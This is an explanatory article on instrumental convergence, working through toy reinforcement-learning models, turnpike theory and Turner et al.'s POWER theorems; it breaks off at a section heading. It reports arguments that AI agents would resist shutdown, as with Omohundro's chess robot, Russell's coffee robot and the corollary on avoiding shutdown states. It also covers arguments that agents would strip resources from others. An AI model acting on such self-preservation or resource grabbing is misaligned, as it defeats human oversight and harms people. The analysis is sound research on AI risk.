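# Why reinforcement learning agents accumulate resources, and how far they do

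## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to accumulate resources?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical scores for how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to raise them. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. An agent often does better at its task if it first gathers resources such as money, tools, energy, computing power or access to other machines. Because these resources help with so many tasks, some researchers expect agents to learn to gather them for almost any task. Others think this expectation mistakenly attributes human ambition to software. The two groups often mean different things by "gather", and a very small game is enough to show the difference.

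### A crafting game

In a hypothetical game that lasts ten steps, the agent stands beside a tree and starts with an empty pack. At each step it picks one of five actions: chop, which adds a log to the pack; make a fishing rod, which uses up two logs; make a pickaxe, which uses three; make a ladder, which uses four; or rest. Trying to make a tool with too few logs does nothing.

The state is the agent's situation at a given step, here the logs in the pack, the tools it has made and the number of steps left. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and so defines the task. One reward function might give ten points for the first pickaxe and nothing for anything else. Giving the ten points for the first ladder instead would set a different task in the same game. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, for instance "chop until there are three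 logs, then make the pickaxe". A policy can be learned through training or, if the game is small enough, calculated exactly.

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the crafting game, an action taken in a given state always has the same result, but a version in which the axe slips one time in five would also be an MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. In the game, it can depend on the agent having three logs in its pack, but not on the order in which the agent collected them.

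What the agent is after, in this model, is the return: the sum of the rewards over an episode (one play of the game), with later rewards usually weighted less. Written out,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Take γ = 0.9 and the pickaxe task. An agent that chops three times and makes the pickaxe on the fourth step earns a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. No policy can beat that, since the pickaxe needs three logs and each log takes a step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a philosophical paper on this whole question, describes the standard setting in nearly the same terms, except that there the agent moves through its states for ever instead of stopping after ten steps.

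A resource is anything an agent can hold or control now that widens or improves what it can do later. Wood is a resource because an agent carrying four logs can make any tool in one step, which an agent with no logs can't do. An object stops being a resource when it can no longer help the agent later. For example, a single log is useless on the tenth and last step because the agent can't make a tool from it.

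Accumulating means building up a stock of a resource before spending it, as the agent does when it chops three logs for its pickaxe. Hoarding means accumulating more than the best policy for the task would. Chopping a fourth log before making the pickaxe lowers the agent's return from 7.29 to 6.56, and chopping nine in total lowers it to 3.87.

The amount an agent gathers doesn't show whether it is hoarding or gathering only what the best policy would. Suppose the game reveals only at the fifth step which tool will score. The best preparation is to have four logs by then, which leaves two unused if the fishing rod scores. That surplus isn't hoarding, because the best policy would have gathered it too. Excess is clear only when gathering lowers the return. In the original game, once the agent has made the pickaxe, it can spend the remaining six steps chopping or resting, and the return is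 7.29 either way.

An agent may gather resources as a terminal goal or an instrumental one. A terminal goal (Tarsney says "final") is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach something else. Wood is an instrumental goal when the reward function gives points for pickaxes, but it would be a terminal goal if the function gave one point per log. An observer who sees only a pack full of wood cannot tell which kind of goal the agent had.

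### Three claims that travel together

The claim that artificial agents tend to acquire resources can mean that resources are useful for most rewards, that training makes agents gather them, or that agents gather more than their task needs. People easily confuse these meanings, but each requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether a resource is useful is a fact about the environment, so it can be checked without training an agent. In the crafting game, one could list some reward functions, work out the best policy for each, and count how many of those policies begin by chopping. Suppose three reward functions give ten points for a rod, a pickaxe and a ladder respectively, and a fourth gives one point for every step of rest. The best policy chops first under each of the first three and never chops under the fourth. That majority depends on the list, and it would disappear if a dozen more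 rewards for various ways of resting were added. A claim about "most" reward functions therefore needs a method of counting them. Tarsney's informal version is that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue the thing in question. Alexander Turner and colleagues built theorems on a measure they named POWER, which is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions.

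The claim about training concerns what a learning process finds. To test it in the game, we would train new agents on each reward function and see whether they learn to chop. They might not, even where wood is indispensable. An untrained agent that picks among the five actions at random will open with chop, chop, chop, pickaxe in only one of 625 games on average. Slower sequences earn the same reward, but until the agent happens to complete one that does, nothing in its experience favours chopping over resting.

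An agent would be hoarding if it chopped nine logs when three would do and earned a lower return as a result. By this definition, an agent that followed the best policy perfectly could never hoard, however useful wood was. If real agents hoard, the cause must be something other than perfect pursuit of the reward, such as a habit left over from training. So even a sound argument that resources are valuable to ideal agents does not directly support the claim that agents take too much.

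### From "basic drives" to instrumental convergence

The modern form of the idea owes most to Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives, including a drive to acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took great care, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

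The argument for this has two parts. The first is that a system able to improve itself has reason to remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste its resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that, in the limit, a system that repairs all such faults behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function scores states. The second is that for almost any such function, more space, time, free energy and matter allow a higher score. A later page on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), applies this to the chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its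 algorithms, and it could use money for chess books and tutors. It also does better to get both early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from using them.

Omohundro said in the talk that he did not care whether the system was made of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In this strongest form, his claim applies whatever the system's goal and however it is built. But his argument that systems will acquire resources, and not just that resources would be useful to them, relies on the systems improving themselves towards perfect rationality. Reinforcement learning as engineers practise it is a different process, and his argument does not settle whether it produces the same behaviour.

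Four years later, in *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is in a wide range of cases, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom was more careful than Omohundro about the limits. He noted that a resource's value depends on what available technology can do with it. An agent may often find that acquiring resources isn't worth the effort when it is difficult, and the same may be true when the agent has rivals of similar strength. But he saw hardly any limit to acquisition for a superintelligence with no rivals and easy space travel.

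In a footnote to that paper, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking indefinitely that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, provided that acquiring the resources had no relevant downside and no other action was expected to do more for the goal. This isn't hoarding under the definition above, because the best policy for the goal as written does the same, though most onlookers would call it hoarding. The excess is relative to the intentions of the designers, who didn't specify when the agent should stop.

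Bostrom moves from "would increase the chances" to "likely to be pursued" with the word "implying", and the philosopher David Thorstad questions that step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates goal realization, the claim that certain things would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, from goal pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In an MDP, whatever counts against the robbery belongs in the reward function too, and the best policy weighs it against the money.

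Thorstad thinks arguments about existential catastrophe need a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This differs from hoarding, because an agent with nine logs hoards but harms nobody, while an agent with a badly written reward function might do enormous damage without hoarding, by taking exactly what its best policy calls for.

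### The charge of anthropomorphism

A blunter objection is that the idea projects human motives onto machines. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, make this objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay on Scientific American's blog network. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. In their view, AI systems had no need to evolve the survival instinct that natural selection gave animals, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They cite orangutans, which are clever but largely solitary, and whose females do not seek dominance.

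Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in a public thread that Parlons Futur later reposted. He gave the example of an MDP in which a robot has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so protecting itself can be part of the optimal solution even with no survival instinct, emotion or desire for power built in. He called this "a simple mathematical observation". Similarly, in the crafting game, the best policy for the pickaxe task includes chopping wood even though nothing in the agent corresponds to a liking for wood.

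Bostrom opened his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so serves many human goals. He also thought that comparing machines with humans could lead people to expect too little accumulation. Humans accumulate wealth largely for status, mates and influence, which might suggest that a machine without these social motives would stop at some modest level. Bostrom called that inference "entirely unwarranted", because his reasons for expecting accumulation concerned what resources can be used to do.

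The charge therefore applies to some of the rhetoric, but not to the claim about usefulness, which doesn't assume any motives. Omohundro, for example, told his audience that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The charge is stronger against the other two claims. Russell's observation is about optimal solutions. It does not establish that a training process will find them, and it gives no reason to expect an agent to want more resources than it needs, which is perhaps the most human-looking trait attributed to these agents.

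Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) raises a different objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, so extra computing power could never lead it to look for ways of winning outside chess. This seems right for closed environments. The crafting game has no action that buys computer time, so no policy for it includes buying any. The objection weakens as the set of actions grows. If an agent can type commands into a computer connected to the internet, its search space already contains many things worth acquiring.

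In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner wrote of the exchange between Russell and LeCun that "confusion hangs thick in the air", though he often agreed with Russell. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about what the agent's objective might be, and then argued about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal in that environment, or that an agent learns to do it.

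## When does gathering first pay, whatever the reward?

If a world is small enough to specify as fully as Turner asked, simple arithmetic shows how often gathering is the best first step. The three models below are illustrations with invented numbers and don't come from the literature. In each, the agent knows the rules and its reward function and follows the best policy, so the results don't depend on training.

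Gathering resources first doesn't help under every reward function. In the crafting game, for example, it didn't help an agent rewarded for resting. A more useful question is how large a share of reward functions make gathering first worthwhile, and what raises or lowers that share.

### One outcome now or nine later

Suppose an agent has one outcome available, which gives a fixed reward at every step forever. It can settle for that outcome now, or first spend d steps gathering a resource that makes nine other outcomes available, each with its own fixed reward. Gathering gives no reward. The ten rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and each set of ten defines one reward function.

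A reward of u at every step, starting now, adds up to u/(1 − γ). If M is the highest of the nine other rewards, gathering first gives γ^d × M/(1 − γ), because everything arrives d steps later. The agent does better to gather when

γ^d × M > u.

The chance that u falls below some number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The chance that gathering wins is therefore the average of γ^d × M, and since the highest of nine such random numbers averages 9/10,

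share of reward functions that favour gathering = 0.9 × γ^d.

An agent that hardly discounts at all would gather first under 90% of reward functions. Under the other 10%, the outcome at hand happens to be the best of the ten, and no amount of patience makes gathering worthwhile. Delay and discounting bring the share down:

| Steps needed to gather | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
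| 1 | 81% | 89% | 90% |
| 10 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 54% | 86% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 33% | 81% |

Gathering is best for more than half of the reward functions if it takes no more than 58 steps at γ = 0.99, or no more than five at γ = 0.9. The discount factor can be read as the chance that the game continues for another step, an interpretation that Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, describes as well known. This helps explain the wide gap, because a game then lasts 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99 but only ten at γ = 0.9, where it will often end before the agent can gather a resource that takes ten steps.

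Each additional option raises the expected best reward by less. A single reward averages 0.50, the best of nine averages 0.90, and the best of 99 averages 0.99. Suppose an agent starts with nine outcomes at hand and could take ten steps to open 90 more. Gathering is better only if all nine rewards at hand fall below the discounted best of the 90, which happens for a share (10/11) × γ^(9d) of reward functions, where d is the ten-step delay. At γ = 0.99 that is 37%, compared with 81% for the agent that started with one outcome and could gain only nine. So even if most agents would gather something, it doesn't follow that most would keep gathering.

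The waiting time makes this a real choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risk, states that when there is no such wait, extra options cannot lower the best achievable value, provided the old options remain available, keep their value and require no more time or resources than before. Tarsney compares a similar result about information to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. He is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because his result covers them only if they help with any end the agent might have, and he grants that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". Even when the rule about extra options applies, it shows only that gathering does no harm, not that it helps.

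The other large assumption is how rewards are drawn. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of uniform draw in its worked example, though its main theorems replace it with an argument about swapping rewards between states. Independent, identical draws give the outcome at hand the same reward distribution as every other outcome, but engineers tend to put a robot next to the job they want it to do. If the reward at hand lies between 0.9 and 1 while the other nine are drawn as before, the 81% in the table falls to about 0.1%.

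Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for this. The options model suggests why the conjecture requires γ to be close to 1, but it contains no other agents to harm, so it can't support the rest of the conjecture.

### A stock that grows

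In the options model, the agent either has the resource or doesn't, but money and computing power come in amounts, and an agent can often use what it has to get more.

Suppose an agent starts with one unit of a stock and earns one point for every unit it spends, while whatever it leaves unspent grows by a factor g at each step. If the agent's discount factor is γ, spending now is worth 1 and spending after n steps is worth (γg)^n, so waiting is better when γg is greater than 1. With growth of 5% a step (g = 1.05), this happens when γ is above about 0.952. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore keeps everything, since γg is 1.0395, while an agent with γ = 0.9 spends at once, since γg is 0.945.

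If the episode lasts 100 steps, the patient agent spends nothing for the first 99, then spends its whole stock of about 125 units on the last. Its return is about 46, compared with 1 for spending immediately. Anyone who watched only the first 90 steps would see an agent that accumulates resources and never uses them, but it isn't hoarding, because this is the best policy.

Without a last step, the patient agent has no best policy. Waiting one more step before spending always raises its return by about 4%, but if it waits forever it earns nothing, which is the worst possible result. Hoarding has no meaning in this case because there is no best policy to compare with.

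The trouble comes from letting the stock grow without limit. If the agent's store holds at most C units, the best policy is to let the stock grow until the store is full, then spend at each step only what growth will replace, a little under 5% of the stock. Starting from a full store, this policy yields 4.76 × C in total, compared with C for spending everything at once.

A risk of loss can remove the reason to wait. If someone has a 5% chance of taking the whole stock at each step, the expected value of waiting one step falls from 1.0395 to 0.9875, and even the patient agent spends immediately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that acquiring resources may provoke responses that reduce their value. A large stock may be safer or more exposed than a small one, depending on the environment, and the model leaves out this effect of size.

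So far every unit the agent spends has been worth the same, which makes all-or-nothing behaviour likely. Suppose instead that the reward at each step is the logarithm of the amount spent. Each doubling then adds the same number of points, and a step on which the agent spends nothing is infinitely bad, so it has to spend something every time. Write k for the stock and c for what the agent spends. Apart from a constant, the value of holding k is log k/(1 − γ). At the best choice of c, moving a little from spending to saving must change nothing:

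1/c = γ/((1 − γ)(k − c)), which gives c = (1 − γ)k.

The agent spends a fixed share 1 − γ of its stock at each step, whatever the growth factor. Faster growth makes saving more productive, but it also makes the agent richer later, so an extra unit then adds less to its reward. With a logarithmic reward, these two effects cancel exactly.

Each step multiplies the stock by γg. An agent with γ = 0.99 uses 1% of its stock a step, and the stock still grows by almost 4% a step, so after 100 steps the agent has about 48 times what it started with. An agent with γ = 0.9, in the same environment and with the same reward at each step, uses 10% of its stock a step and has less than half a percent of the original amount left after 100 steps.

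### A task that needs only one success

An agent with a limited goal can still benefit from gathering extra resources, because each extra unit can make success more likely. Suppose a task gives one point for the first success and nothing for any others. Each unit of some resource, such as a seed that might sprout, has a 0.8 chance of working, independently of the others, and the agent has to decide in advance how many units to gather. With n units, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2^n. The first unit adds 0.8 to that chance, the second 0.16, the third 0.032 and the fourth 0.0064.

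If the agent loses 0.01 points for each unit it gathers, it stops at three, because a fourth would add less than 0.01 points. If it loses a millionth of a point per unit, it stops at nine. Making the deduction ten thousand times smaller only triples the stock, which gives some support to the hope that small deductions will limit how much an agent gathers. Experimenters can vary the deduction and measure whether a trained agent's stock changes with it.

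Delay alone can limit gathering, even without an explicit penalty for each unit. If each unit takes one step to gather, an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 stops at three units, and one with γ = 0.9 stops at two.

When the agent gives up nothing to gather a unit, not even time, it never has a reason to stop. Three units give a 99.2% chance of success and four give 99.84%, but no number gives certainty. Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent is in the same position because it can never be completely sure that it has reached its goal. But if the agent could try each unit as it came and reliably see whether it had worked, it would need 1.25 units on average and would have no use for more after the first success.

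A designer could also change the goal so that any plan with at least a 99% chance of success counts as good enough. Herbert Simon proposed this sort of rule in 1956 and called it satisficing. Three units and three hundred would then both be enough, and the agent would have no reason under this rule to choose the smaller number. To rule out the larger stock, the designer would need to add a penalty or an explicit limit.

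### Turnpike theory

Economists found a similar pattern in models of economic planning, and Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it after the turnpike in 1958. They considered a planner who starts with stocks of various goods and wants to finish with as much as possible of some chosen mix. Since goods help to produce other goods, some proportions allow the whole economy to grow faster than others. If the planning period is long enough, the best plan stays close to the fastest-growing proportions most of the time, whatever mix the planner wants at the end. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) quotes their comparison to a long drive on which "it will always pay to get on to the turnpike", even if that adds a little distance at either end.

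A planner who wants only bread would therefore spend most of the plan on tractors, fertilizer and whatever else makes the economy grow, and would switch to baking near the end. A planner who wants only furniture would do much the same for most of the plan. This is very close to the instrumental convergence thesis, and Turner and colleagues name turnpike theory as a forerunner of their work.

In *Turnpike Theory*, McKenzie (1976) derived theorems of this kind by what he called the value loss method. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each step away from the turnpike reduces what a plan can finally achieve by at least 2%, and getting onto the turnpike at the start and off it at the end reduces it by at most half. A plan that uses the turnpike then achieves at least half of the ideal result, while a plan that spends 35 steps elsewhere achieves at most 0.98^35 of it, or about 49%. So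 the best plan spends at most 34 steps away from the turnpike, whether it lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

McKenzie's model allows production to change over time but includes no uncertainty. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, had already examined how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) extends the theory to two-player games. In a long game, the optimal strategies depart from a stationary pair only near the end, whatever the value assigned to the final state. The planner in all this work optimizes exactly, and needs enough time to make up for what it loses by getting on and off the turnpike.

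A turnpike can also require an agent to reduce its stock. Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the theory with a fishery in which the highest sustainable density of fish is 5. With their numbers, the best plan is to bring the density to 2.75 and hold it there until near the end. If the density starts at 0.5, the agent does not fish until the stock recovers, but if it starts at 4.5, the agent fishes at the maximum rate until the stock has fallen. Near the end the agent fishes hard again, because fish left in the water are worth nothing once the plan is over. Long plans in this example all keep a moderate stock for most of their length, and they build it up only if the density starts below 2.75.

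The most relevant version for reinforcement learning covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and Piunovskiy gives a short proof. Suppose that if the task never ended, every wrong action would be worth at least 0.1 less than the best one. Discounting shrinks the influence of a final-state reward with every step between the decision and the end. Once that influence is below 0.05, half that gap, it can't make a wrong action look best. If the final reward shifts values by at most 10, it can affect only the last 528 steps at γ = 0.99, and only the last 51 at γ = 0.9. Before that, the best policy is the same for every final reward within that limit, as long as each state has a single best action.

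This result lets the final reward vary but holds the rewards along the way fixed, and changing those can change the turnpike. If they are all zero, so that only the final state counts, every action is equally good in the endless discounted task and the theorem rules out none of them. The economists' planner also cares only about the end, but in that setting the technology of production determines the turnpike. The theory comes closest there to holding whatever the reward, but it requires stocks that can multiply and that the planner can convert into whatever it finally wants.

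Without discounting, Piunovskiy needs a further condition, and he gives an example where the turnpike property fails. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version in *Turnpike Properties for Exploratory Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control with Indefinite Cost Functionals* for a controller that deliberately randomizes its actions, as many learning agents do to explore. But their controller already has the optimal randomized policy, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a learner would find it.

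### Resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Turnpike theory barely covers the question of whose resources the planner uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model around that question in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They wanted to put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. At the time, they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

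The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions require certain resources, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region separately and adds the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region gets the same score, so anything it does there is purely instrumental.

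A "cheap lunch", in their terms, is a series of actions in one region that may need some resources to start but returns them all and produces extra. Solar panels that return more energy than it took to make them are an example. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If an optimal plan's actions in the other regions leave enough resources spare to start the lunch, taking it does no harm, so there is also an optimal plan that takes resources from that region.

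Under that theorem, a plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. In the crafting game, for example, chopping and resting earned the same return once the agent had made its pickaxe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result by adding a condition. If the region's resources let the agent achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes something from the region. They extend this to an agent that does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's own state could matter to it.

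Their example, the Bit Universe, illustrates the trade. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It scores points for every bit that ends as a 1, with a different weight for each region. In a small case with two regions of four bits, the agent's home region starts as all 0s, and each bit there is worth one point if it becomes a 1. The other region starts as all 1s, each worth w points.

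If the agent uses only its home region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for two points. If it burns the four bits next door instead, it can flip all four at home, for four points. Leaving the neighbouring region alone gives 2 + 4w in total, so the agent burns the whole region if w is below one half and leaves it untouched if w is above. Concern for the region therefore protects it only if that concern outweighs what the agent could gain by using the energy.

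Even an agent that cares strongly about the neighbouring bits won't necessarily leave them alone if they aren't already as it wants them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent will turn almost every 0 in such a region into a 1 or burn it for energy. Any people who live there and want some other arrangement lose out either way.

The paper uses the model to answer several critics. Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. The paper replies that, even with plenty elsewhere, such machines would leave Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more than they were worth. It finds this implausible because sunlight and living matter provide so much energy. Mark Waser had suggested that cooperation is also useful for most goals, and the paper answers that the agent would trade only while trade brought in more than force.

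These replies depend on how little an agent loses by taking resources in the model. The agent can act for as many steps as it likes and only the final state counts, so delay doesn't reduce its reward. Holding resources doesn't reduce it either, and having more of them never removes an option. This is the options model with γ = 1, the case where gathering looks best. If rewards were discounted, storage carried a penalty or neighbours fought back, an agent might well have enough elsewhere and never take the last region. Tipler's claim would then depend on how large these losses are, which the theorems don't settle.

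The model also assumes that the sets of states, actions and resources are all finite, that regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and that the agent finds the best plan exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that such exact maximization is intractable in any realistic environment, and that their results may have little bearing on the strategies that a particular limited algorithm will find. They expect a sufficiently powerful system that approximates a maximizer to strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they don't prove this.

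## What has been proved about agents that choose optimally?

The models in the last section depended on a particular delay, growth rate or way of drawing rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold across many environments. They describe what an agent can do in an environment with no reward function, then count how many reward functions would make each choice optimal. Their theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy in MDPs with finitely many states and actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, keeping more options open is optimal at least as often as keeping fewer. None of the theorems is about money, tools or any other stock, and people disagree about how much the theorems imply about accumulating resources.

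### A graph without rewards

The paper's running example is a graph with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right or enter a dead end, where it stays forever. The dead end can represent shutdown. Going left leads to a hallway that opens onto two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay in A as long as it likes, but if it enters B, it must return to A on the next step. Going right leads to a second hallway, which opens onto rooms C and D. The agent can stay in either room or move between them. The agent can never return to a hallway or to the start.

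A policy determines how often the agent visits each state. Turner and colleagues record this in a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits to each state. A visit t steps from now counts as γ^t of a visit. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in A and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to A. If it alternates between A and B, it makes about 5.3 to A and 4.7 to B. The return is the sum of each state's discounted visits times its reward, so two policies with the same visit distribution earn the same return under every reward function.

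The paper formally defines an agent's options as the set of visit distributions available to it. An agent in the dead end has only one. An agent at the start has four that begin by going left and six that begin by going right. Some options are never worth choosing over the others. For example, an agent in C could alternate between C and D forever, but it would always do at least as well by settling in whichever room has the higher reward. The paper calls these options dominated, and they can be left out of the theorems.

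### How POWER works

The formula for POWER averages an agent's prospects over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s, γ) is the return of the best policy that starts there. The average is over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without that fraction, the figure would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

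Suppose every state's reward comes independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the dead end the agent gets a single random reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2. In C it can have the better of two rewards forever, and the better of two such draws averages 2/3. Room A falls in between. The agent can take the better of A and B on the next step, but if B is better it has to spend every second step back in A. This gives

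POWER(A, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states where POWER is higher. The term compares actions and doesn't imply that the agent wants power. When an agent is patient, a move it can reverse in one step barely changes its POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So if an agent could always gain or give up a coin in one step, holding the coin would add almost nothing to its POWER.

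The measure also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. As the paper points out, there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix defines a version based on the policies an agent knows.

### What "most rewards" means

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, if only the dead end gives any reward, the dead end has the highest POWER in the graph. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, a collection they call the orbit of a reward function.

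Take a reward function that gives 0 in one state and 1 in each of the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each place the 0 could go. If the 0 is in the left hallway, the agent does better going right. It also does better going right if the 0 is in A, because an agent that goes left can't avoid A for long. If the 0 is in the right hallway, the agent does better going left. In the other five cases, left and right are equally good. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote, and here right wins two to one with five abstentions.

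Right sometimes only ties such a vote. If one state gives a reward of 1 and the other seven give 0, each side gets three votes and two abstain. The paper's definition of "most" allows for ties, because a claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as oppose it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, since a tie in every orbit would satisfy it. The same definition works for probability distributions over rewards, with orbits formed by reassigning which state gets which distribution.

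The proof that left can never win relies on pairing reward functions. Suppose that under some reward function the best return from going left is 8 and the best from going right is 6. If we then swap the rewards of the two hallways, those of A and C, and those of B and D, going right is worth at least 8, because anything the agent could do on the left before the swap has an exact counterpart on the right. Going left is worth at most 6, because anything the agent can do there matches something it could have done on the right before the swap. The dead end keeps its old reward, so it can't be worth more than the better side.

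Every reward function that favours left therefore has a twin that favours right. No two share a twin, because repeating the swap recovers the original. More reward functions can favour right than left, because some that favour right have a twin that favours neither. In the first example, the reward function with a 0 in A favours right, but its twin, with the 0 in C, favours neither because the agent can settle in D.

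### Four theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. Suppose that swapping certain pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every undominated option at the second state into an option at the first. Then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most bounded distributions of reward, at every discount factor from 0 to 1. If the first state has an undominated option left over, the reverse is not true at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. In the graph, C has at least as much POWER as A in this sense, and staying in D is the option left over.

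Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state. It applies when the options that begin with the first action include a copy, under the same kind of swap, of those that begin with the second. If the agent can't return to its present state after the second action, the first action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. The first action is also optimal at least as often, provided the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them now, or an action with identical effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase would therefore tend not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options.

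"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that the required symmetries are hard to satisfy. The copied outcomes must match the originals in timing as well as in number. In the last section's options model, for example, swapping states can't remove the delay before the nine extra outcomes, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. Its conclusion can also fail in that model. With a ten-step delay and γ = 0.9, gathering was best under only 31% of reward functions.

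Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing because it applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. For this agent, only the share of time it spends in each state in the long run matters. In the graph, the possible endings are staying in the dead end, staying in A, C or D, and alternating between two rooms. Suppose one set of endings includes a copy of another set, and the remaining undominated endings have no states in common with either. Then, for most distributions of reward, finishing in the first set is optimal at least as often as finishing in the second.

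The options model meets this condition, since nine of its ten endings can be reached by gathering first and the other cannot. If the ten rewards all differ, gathering first is best under 90% of their rearrangements, which matches the earlier figure for an agent that hardly discounts.

Corollary 6.14 applies when there are at least two states in which an agent could stay forever. For most distributions over reward functions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of these states is optimal at least as often as ending up in it. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false. Shutdown is often a state of this kind in the MDPs that people use for training, so agents that maximize average reward tend to avoid it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left means running into a ghost, while going elsewhere lets the player reach thousands of other endings. Staying alive is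 therefore better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The corollary covers only where agents end up, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever might still pass through it.

These results compare two actions at a time, so an action that "tends to be optimal" can be best for fewer than half of reward functions. In the graph, going right leads to the most options. If rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution and the agent maximizes its average reward, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and entering the dead end (shutdown) for 24%. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for about three-quarters of them.

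### When seeking POWER is a detour

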